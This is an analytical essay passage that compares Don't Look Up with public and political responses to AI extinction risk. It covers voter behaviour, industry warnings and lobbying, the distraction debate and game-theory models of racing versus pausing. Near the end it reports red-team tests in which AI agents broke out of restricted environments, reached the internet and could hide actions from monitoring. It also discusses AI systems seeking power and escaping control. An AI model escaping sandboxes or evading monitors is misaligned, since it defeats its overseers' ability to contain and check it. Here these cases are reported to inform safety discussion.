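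Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but voters rewarded disaster relief from earlier in a president's term about as much as relief from the final year, so they were not impatient in the usual sense. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one term, so the problem was not simply that a later president got the credit. Relief won votes for the president's party only when it went directly to individuals, as compensation to farmers does. Clearing debris from a whole town won no detectable votes.

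Gilens and colleagues questioned whether voters were to blame. Healy and Malhotra had measured votes without asking anyone what they wanted, and voters can't reward politicians for a flood wall they have never heard of. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Gilens and colleagues also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

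Survey respondents can easily vote for an imaginary governor because they have just been told what he did. Gilens and colleagues also had some evidence from real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had put on general election ballots and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that legislatures put on general election ballots in a similar period. Some of the 11 were held soon after a disaster, when support was probably unusually high.

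The two sets of results are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely notice it. Politicians may also misjudge voters. State legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on a 2022 study of legislators.

The same thing could happen with AI. Polls show that most Americans would accept slower development, but if a politician prevented a catastrophe by slowing it, voters would see only the drawbacks and not the catastrophe they had avoided. A government that failed to prevent extinction, however, could not win votes afterwards by helping the victims, as it can after a flood.

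### Sudden dangers and slow ones

Most of these mechanisms concern dangers that are far off or hard to see, and the comet in *Don't Look Up* is neither. It will hit within about six months, on a date astronomers can calculate, and eventually anyone can see it in the sky. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss six months away still counts for 98 percent as much as the same loss today. Nobody in the film has to anticipate exponential growth, either. The characters take cues from cheerful television hosts, and Orlean thinks about the midterm elections, but discounting and slow growth explain almost nothing about their behavior. They explain much more about how people respond to climate change, the danger McKay had in mind.

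The danger from AI builds slowly, like climate change, because AI systems improve over years, but a superintelligence that escaped control might do its damage very quickly, like the comet. The comet has a known impact date, whereas researchers disagree about when superintelligence might arrive. Some expect it within a few years and others only after several decades, if at all.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay used a die to illustrate the difficulty with a danger that has no known date. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game. If AGI arrived this way, with one roll a year, a careful forecaster would correctly say "about twenty years" every year, including the last one. Real forecasts have not behaved quite like this. AI researchers gave much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, so they do seem to learn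 something as AI improves. But they could still have little warning of the final step.

If people believed the danger was three years away, discounting would hardly matter, because a loss three years away keeps 89 percent of its value at a 4 percent rate. People would probably also give the danger more attention relative to their other worries. Politicians might fear that the disaster would happen while they were in office, although Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters would still not reward them much for quiet preparation. But people would still have no past extinction to remember, and as long as experts disagreed, anyone who wanted to stay calm could follow an expert who was not worried.

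These effects depend on when people expect the danger to come, which may be very different from when it will come. The main polls on extinction include no questions about timing, so we can't tell from them whether Americans who fear AI expect the danger in their own lifetimes or much later. If most think it is a century away, it is easier to understand why they give it a low priority, even if they are wrong about the date.

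### Biases that can also exaggerate fear

The same mechanisms can make people too afraid. McKee told Greenberg that some people accept the danger from AI because they watched the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, while others dismiss it because those films are fiction. Greenberg noticed that a detailed story about how AI might kill everyone is easier to picture than an abstract argument. An audience may therefore find the story more convincing as details are added, even though each one makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

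A frightening event can also lead governments to overreact. Healy and Malhotra point out that the United States invested heavily in prevention after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by tightening airport security, which passengers see every time they fly. They suggest that voters may have encouraged too much prevention in this case. When people take cues from one another, alarm can also spread as easily as calm. Researchers who work in the same few laboratories and read the same essays might frighten one another, just as the students in the smoky room reassured one another.

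Pointing out a bias therefore doesn't settle who is right about AI. One person in the village by the lake might fear a flood because his grandfather drowned, while his neighbors feel safe because they have never seen one. Neither has a good reason, and they can find out who is right only by measuring the water. Critics who dismiss fear of AI as a product of science fiction, and campaigners who dismiss calm as availability bias, still have to make a separate case about the danger itself.

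Voters who expect extinction but do not make it a priority seem to be an exception, because they already accept the danger. Even they may have a reason other than bias. When Bechtel and Mannino gave randomly chosen people different information about what preparation would cost and how much damage it would prevent, both Democrats and Republicans supported it more when it was cheaper or more effective. A voter who believes that AI will probably kill everyone, but has never heard of a measure that would stop it, has little reason to choose a candidate on that issue.

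## Who warns, who reports and who profits

People who use *Don't Look Up* to explain inaction on AI risk blame vested interests as well as bias and distraction. These interests are easy to see in the film because different people warn about the comet, report on it and hope to profit from it. Dibiasky and Mindy, who give the warning, gain nothing if the comet hits. The breakfast show hosts want a cheerful program, and Isherwell wants the comet's minerals. With AI, many of the people who give the warnings also build the technology or own shares in the companies that do.

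### The warnings of September and November 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly.

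Coxon later told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. He feared a future system that would improve itself faster than anyone could supervise it, and he expected it soon. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* also quotes his appeal to researchers still at the companies to demand different conditions instead of keeping their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

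Several insiders publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nautilus collected other replies. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had also worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave even worse odds than Hubinger. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, apologized to people who were only now learning that AI could kill everyone. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed.

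On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned that models would soon be able to do AI research and improve themselves. His main example was a new claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Wang argued that AI research is less demanding than such a proof, but the example was weak because nobody had yet verified the proof. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. He also called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable, and wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path".

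Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of the post but, according to Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Wang posted again the next day, still without promising that Meta would slow down. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reprints this second message, in which he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers, not to make AI improve itself. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected Wang's premise. She thinks no superintelligence is coming and that the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software.

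Neither of the film's astronomers is in Wang's position, though Mindy comes closest until he breaks with the administration. Coxon also left, but Hubinger, who agrees with him, has stayed. Someone who believes the race will continue without them can reasonably stay and try to make it safer. That belief is also a convenient reason to keep a well-paid job, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger.

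### Whether the warnings are advertising

A product that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that skeptics see the industry's warnings as partly an attempt to make its products look all-powerful, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has made a related criticism for years. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes her distrust of people who invest heavily in AI companies and switch from praising the technology to warning about it. Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda de que podamos controlar una* reports that some readers similarly saw Wang's post as a story he has to sell as Meta's head of superintelligence.

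One way to test this is to ask what the person giving a warning gains or loses by it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he gains nothing if the company's value rises. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had just called that company irresponsible, so he is unlikely to have been promoting it. The same interview weakens his accusation somewhat, because Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

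Statements are weaker evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 percent better chance that humanity survives. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade. Coxon also said that executives express more fear in private than in public, the opposite of what an advertiser would do. If true, this would count strongly against the criticism, but outsiders have only his word for it. The answers researchers gave to AI Impacts' surveys are better evidence of sincerity, because the respondents had little to gain by exaggerating. The median respondent still gave extinction a 5 percent chance.

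Some AI companies have also funded efforts to regulate their industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a political group that wants stricter oversight of AI. That would be an expensive and indirect way to advertise its products. Strict rules could still benefit Anthropic, since less careful or less wealthy competitors may find them harder to follow, but the company could expect that benefit and still sincerely want the rules.

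The criticism that the warnings are advertising is therefore weak against Coxon and stronger against executives who describe a catastrophe without committing to anything that would prevent it. It can't show that the warnings are false. A roofer who says a roof is about to collapse will profit from the repair, but the owner can have someone else inspect it. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence in advance, so the public has to rely on the warners' judgment and has more reason than usual to care about their motives. But profit is an unusual motive for announcing a danger, since companies whose products harmed people in the past more often denied the danger than announced it.

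### How the press has treated the danger

The breakfast hosts in the film joke about the comet until Dibiasky loses her temper. The best-known real counterpart is an exchange at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. TIME had just published an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that everyone on Earth would die if companies kept developing AI as they were. Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the prediction and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and she joked about his delivery before saying that the government had a process for dealing with AI's risks. The exchange closely resembles the scene in the film, but Doocy's deadpan wording encouraged the laughter, and one exchange is weak evidence about the press corps as a whole.

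Other journalists dismissed the danger that year without joking about it. *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A week later, according to the philosophical article *Big bang, low bar*, the *Washington Post* called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". The article objects to both pieces. Tegmark complained the same year that journalists would rather discuss jobs.

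In the film, the media mostly play the comet down, but some press coverage of AI in 2023 was alarmist. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI, by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, to support the point that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up the theme of extinction. Within a few months, the same danger was treated as a joke at the White House, as a distraction by the editors of a scientific journal and as material for frightening headlines in British newspapers.

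By September 2026 the warnings were major news. Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills. (Fortune says that they reached more than 100 million people, but the same person can view a post several times.) Tom's Guide, a site best known for reviewing phones and laptops, wrote in *How AI 'Could kill us all'* that "suddenly, everyone is talking about AI killing us". An interviewer on the cable channel NewsNation asked Kelly Loeffler, a member of the Trump administration, whether the administration shared the concern that AI could end humanity within a decade. Doocy had asked a similar question three years earlier. Loeffler answered seriously, but turned to a different subject, saying that what we know about AI is "that we are in a race with China". She added that the government wanted to manage the technology responsibly.

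The mistakes in this coverage also tended to make the story more dramatic, whereas the film's hosts play theirs down. Fortune's headline said that Coxon had quit over what he saw in three years at "the lab", and NDTV said he had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had been there for four months. ETV Bharat reported that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved, while Common Dreams and Xataka said that the proof still needed checking.

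Some journalists took the danger seriously but thought extinction was the wrong thing to argue about. A commentary in TheWrap, which covers the entertainment business, called the question of whether AI will kill everyone "less relevant" than why nobody had done anything about oversight. It questioned why an ordinary person would worry about a threat a decade away when AI might take their job, raise the price of their next laptop or bring a data center to their town, but said the warnings should at least have people paying attention. American voters seem to have reasoned similarly two months later, when AI was not among their main issues.

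Intense coverage can also fade after a few weeks. Wang's post brought the subject back in November, but again it was an insider who prompted the coverage. If journalists report the danger mainly when someone resigns or posts a frightening message, the companies and their employees largely decide when the public hears about it. Fithian objected to this too, and wanted public debate to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry".

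### Whether a disaster film changes its viewers

Sirota doubts that any film could now influence a government the way he says *WarGames* did. The best-known research on disaster films and public opinion concerns *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change causes a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans that year and found that people who had seen the film were more worried about climate change, and more willing to act on it, than people who had not. Some of this difference may have existed before they saw the film, because people who already care about the climate are more likely to go.

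Thomas Lowe and colleagues reduced this problem in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006) by questioning British viewers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. The viewers became more concerned about climate change, and many said they wanted to act, but they did not know what they could do. They also came to think climate change was less likely to cause extreme events, apparently because they had trouble separating the science from the drama. A film about AI might likewise make people more worried while making the danger seem more like fiction. McKee has already noticed some people dismissing the danger because of the *Terminator* films.

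### The companies and their money

Isherwell has to persuade only President Orlean. He is one of her largest donors, and she calls back a mission already on its way. The AI industry has far more at stake than he does at that point, because it has already made its investments. Technology companies put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI, and the value of Nvidia, which makes the chips most of them use, rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in late 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

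The industry spends a small part of its money on lobbying the government. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

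From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. These figures add up to about $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, while OpenAI had never passed $1 million in a quarter before 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

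These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the lobbying has been as much about preventing regulation as about winning government support. OpenAI's third-quarter filing also mentions safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Such protection might help companies warn each other about dangerous behavior in their models or help them avoid competing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Infobae that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation, but Anthropic has spent money on the other side.

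That split is easiest to see in the 2026 election campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the group's funds at $125 million. Its main donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its advertisements are about the economy or immigration and may never mention AI. Public First, on the other side, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

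The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but this was hardly a victory for light regulation, because the side that wanted regulation had spent almost twice as much and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

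After this the super PACs mostly avoided close races. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The effort failed after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

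He may be right about elections, but money for a candidate in a safe seat can buy a good relationship with someone who is certain to be in Congress. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which studies political money, told Scripps News before the vote that the spending would pay off once the new Congress met. TheWrap reports that technology companies have also courted the Trump administration with gifts and donations towards the president's ballroom, which is closer to Isherwell's methods. The record supports McKay's picture of rich people buying access, but it doesn't show anyone buying a decision as directly as Isherwell does, and some of the money came from a company that wants stricter rules.

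### Nobody made the comet

The most important difference between Isherwell and the AI companies is that the companies are creating the danger themselves. The comet will hit the Earth unless somebody acts, but people could in principle avoid the danger from superintelligence by not building it. This makes the companies more responsible than Isherwell for the danger, if it is real. It also explains why so many of the people warning about AI are insiders. Astronomers can study a comet without having a financial stake in it, but much of what researchers know about advanced AI comes from building it, usually for a company that hopes to sell it.

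The difference also makes the case for continuing much stronger than Isherwell's. Nobody can use his minerals or profit from them until the comet has been broken up and collected, whereas AI is already useful. In a Pew survey that the Los Angeles Times cites, 62 percent of American adults said they interact with it at least several times a week. Its supporters expect more advanced systems to help cure diseases and address climate change. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors technological development, called a proposed ban on superintelligence a "profound mistake", arguing that America would lose its lead while China carried on. Someone who agrees need not be greedy or foolish, because stopping would have real disadvantages.

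People who want to stop can reply that most of these present benefits do not depend on superintelligence. Fithian proposed that companies stop training new frontier models, the most capable ones, so that society could adapt to the technology it already has. People would keep today's systems but give up, at least for a time, whatever better ones would have achieved. The size of that loss is as uncertain as the danger, whereas the sacrifice in the film is easy to judge because nobody needs the comet.

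### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

AI already causes harm through biased decisions, false information and invasions of privacy. Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, which suits the companies responsible for them. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies use the long-term danger to look concerned about safety while escaping pressure over what they do now. *Nature*'s editorial made a similar case, adding that talk of extinction encourages countries to race each other and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the criticism to rich countries, where people can fear for humanity's future while knowing little about those already suffering elsewhere. It cites misinformation in Kenya as an example of existing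 harm.

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps and found several of them unsupported. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction increased. But they thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT's success had caused both the investment and the fear. More investment also wouldn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them. And academics, politicians and many others had signed the same public statement warning of extinction as the executives. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, so he has an interest in the outcome.

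Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the criticism. If talk of extinction distracts people, reading about it should make them less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

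Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and a dash means they report no such result.

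| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, and in the first experiment increased it. The only result that supports the distraction criticism is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, whose published figures are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group of that experiment, people thought present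 harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both, and it agrees with the British survey in which COVID-19 hardly displaced concern about the climate. But five headlines are very different from years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could give every one a ten. Newspaper editors do have to choose which story goes on the front page, and governments have to choose which problems to fund.

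Most of the critics worry about distraction in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to official agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. A House of Lords committee raised the same concern when it said that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

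Events in late 2026 give some reason to doubt that American politics was distracted in this way. During the quarter in which Coxon resigned, Anthropic was lobbying on bills about children's online safety and about who should pay for data centers' electricity, so Congress had not dropped those subjects. In November, Stan reports, voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In his response to Wang's post, Senator Bernie Sanders called for both a ban on superintelligence and a national moratorium on data centers. These examples can't show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. Congress might have passed a children's safety law sooner, or research on bias might have received more money. Finding out would require comparing how legislatures and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings became prominent.

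## Whether there is a remedy, and what has been done

Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, a political remedy that would avoid the danger by keeping the machine from being built. The other main proposal is to solve alignment, a technical remedy that would make a ban unnecessary. A remedy exists if either approach would work in time. In *Don't Look Up*, President Orlean's rockets are already on their way to the comet when she calls them back.

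### The technical remedy

AI researchers have nothing like those rockets. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and Tegmark had said much the same about the whole field three years earlier. Employees of other companies are worried too. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong.

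Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why alignment is hard. Developers have to specify a system's goals, and even if they choose well, training may give the system slightly different ones. A small difference could be dangerous, because a capable system has a reason to seek power whatever its goal is. If AI starts to improve AI quickly, a method that controlled one system may fail on a far more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to find another. These difficulties don't show that alignment is impossible, and Katzke and Futerman say experts disagree about how hard it is.

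Companies have struggled even with the easier task of keeping current systems inside a test environment. After a research model got limited access to the internet in September 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according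 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Engineers make most software safer by finding flaws and patching them. This works because someone can still make the repair after a failure, which might not be true if a superintelligence escaped.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

Not building a superintelligence would certainly work if everyone complied. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Most critics of the statement thought such a prohibition was unfeasible, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They set out the problem as a game between two states, each of which chooses to race or to pause. Their formula for what a state can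 expect from its choice is

payoff = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own superintelligence stays under control, and r is the chance that its rival's does. Each chance equals 1 if the state building that system pauses to make it safe. A safe victory is worth 1, W is the winner's advantage over the loser, and C is the loss from a catastrophe, which both states suffer.

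The table applies the formula to two equally capable states, A and B. The loser gets nothing (W = 1), and a catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good (C = 5). Each state has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. In one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues examine, a state that races against one that pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. They set the risk from racing at 15 percent. The other two columns change only that risk.

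| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if the risk is 5% | If it is 15% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.65 |
| Pause | Race | −0.02 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.23 | −0.33 | −1.15 |

At a risk of 5 percent, A does better by racing than by pausing, whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.23 against −0.02). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 0.23, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem.

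At a risk of 15 percent, A should pause if B pauses and race if B races. Both states would prefer that both pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the real situation better. At 30 percent, A should pause even if B races, because a second racer would make a catastrophe more likely. With these payoffs, the first situation gives way to the second at a risk of about 6.5 percent, and the second to the third at about 22 percent.

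These thresholds depend heavily on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing the race. If extinction were fifty times as bad as victory is good, the threshold would be below 1 percent for two states that trusted each other to pause together, and about 3 percent for either to pause alone. A government that gave extinction that much weight and accepted Hinton's 10 percent would therefore pause whatever its rivals did.

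Suppose instead that one state is ahead and would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. By the same formula, the leader should pause, even if the other state races, once a catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good. The state behind should keep racing until a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, because racing is its only real chance of winning. A leader that pauses therefore can't assume that others will follow.

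Companies face a similar choice, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyze for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can develop AI at full speed or only as fast as safety research advances. If both start level with safety research, both do better by holding back only when

h ≥ (1 − g)k

where h is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and k is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race. Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half speed. Holding back then pays only if racing carries a risk of at least 5 percent a year, which adds up to about 40 percent over a decade. The public would hardly accept such a risk, but these firms count only the profits they would lose, not the people who would die. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms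 which also cared about other people's losses would find it easier to hold back.

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also has a threshold. Players earn more in every round by developing unsafely, whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn twice as much per round as two safe ones. Safe play by both becomes better overall only when the risk of losing everything can exceed about 13 percent. These thresholds all come from invented payoffs, so none is a forecast. In every case, though, restraint becomes easier as the players' estimates of the danger rise.

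Nobody has a comparable reason to refuse to help stop the comet. A country that does nothing saves the cost of some rockets but gains no lead over its rivals, because the comet will kill its own people too. It might hope that another country will pay for the mission, but one successful mission protects everybody. With AI, every developer able to build a superintelligence has to refrain, because a single one that continues can make the others' restraint useless.

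Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest could lead states to stop. Their article is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition. The payoff of 0.50 for pausing together assumes that one of the two states eventually builds a safe superintelligence. If alignment never succeeds, that payoff never comes, and the states would have to keep forgoing the gains from superintelligence while either might still try to seize them. A pause is therefore much easier to sustain if people expect alignment to succeed. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single rational actor, while admitting that real governments play "nested games" such as elections. Orlean, who delays because of the midterms, would not behave as their formula predicts.

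### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown point out that it would delay new medicines and other benefits of more advanced AI. Supporters can answer that a late cure still helps later generations, while no cure helps anyone after extinction. This is a good defense of a temporary pause, but a permanent ban would give up some benefits forever.

The definition in Sanders's bill makes this loss larger. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would therefore cover AGI as well as machines far more capable than people, and AGI could do much of the useful work that supporters hope for. A narrower definition would give up less of that work, but it might allow a company to build a system that could then improve itself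 past the limit.

Rivalry with China is the most common objection in American politics. Roussel and colleagues cite an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It gave the example of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement under which China stops too.

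Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a country acting in its own interest would be unwise to stop alone. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they should build it. But they should not build it if they put their own risk of losing control above 20 percent, or if they think extinction is much worse than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton took the second view when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

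Their main reply is that racing could provoke the rival. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and a nuclear-armed country that believes this may attack before its opponent finishes. It may also steal the technology, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. If spying works, the leader gains little by racing, and if it fails, the rival has more reason to attack. The leader would escape this problem only if the rival did not understand what was coming, did not know how close the leader was, or expected to win anyway. The argument is convincing if superintelligence would be decisive, but if its military value were modest, neither the race nor the attack would make much sense.

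Critics also object that restrictions would concentrate power. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect government intervention to protect the leading companies, and requiring a license to build large models could well do so. Katzke and Futerman worry more about the power of superintelligence itself. Whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their own country and foreign ones, which would make a coup far easier. If the race to build it were secret, voters and courts would have little chance to supervise whoever gained that control. Market dominance is the smaller danger, and competition law offers some protection against it.

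Enforcement is the hardest problem to solve. The journalist at SBS could not see how rivals would check that the others had stopped. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because a project on this scale needs a lot of electricity, specialized equipment and scarce researchers, which other governments can monitor. They think China would notice if the United States were close to success. However, an inspector who sees a data center only from outside cannot tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Fudenberg and Koh also show that firms find it harder to hold back together when they can hide their newest systems for a while, because a cheater can build a longer lead before anyone responds. Supporters of an agreement sometimes cite the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but to verify an AI agreement, inspectors would have to enter buildings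 that companies and armies want to keep private.

A workable political remedy is therefore possible but does not yet exist. In the film, President Orlean could have saved the Earth by letting the mission to deflect the comet continue. A real president who accepted that AI is dangerous would still have to negotiate with China and agree on how inspections would work.

### Binding measures

Whether AI risk is being neglected also depends on what governments and companies have done with the powers they already have. The table sorts the main measures by whether anyone can enforce them.

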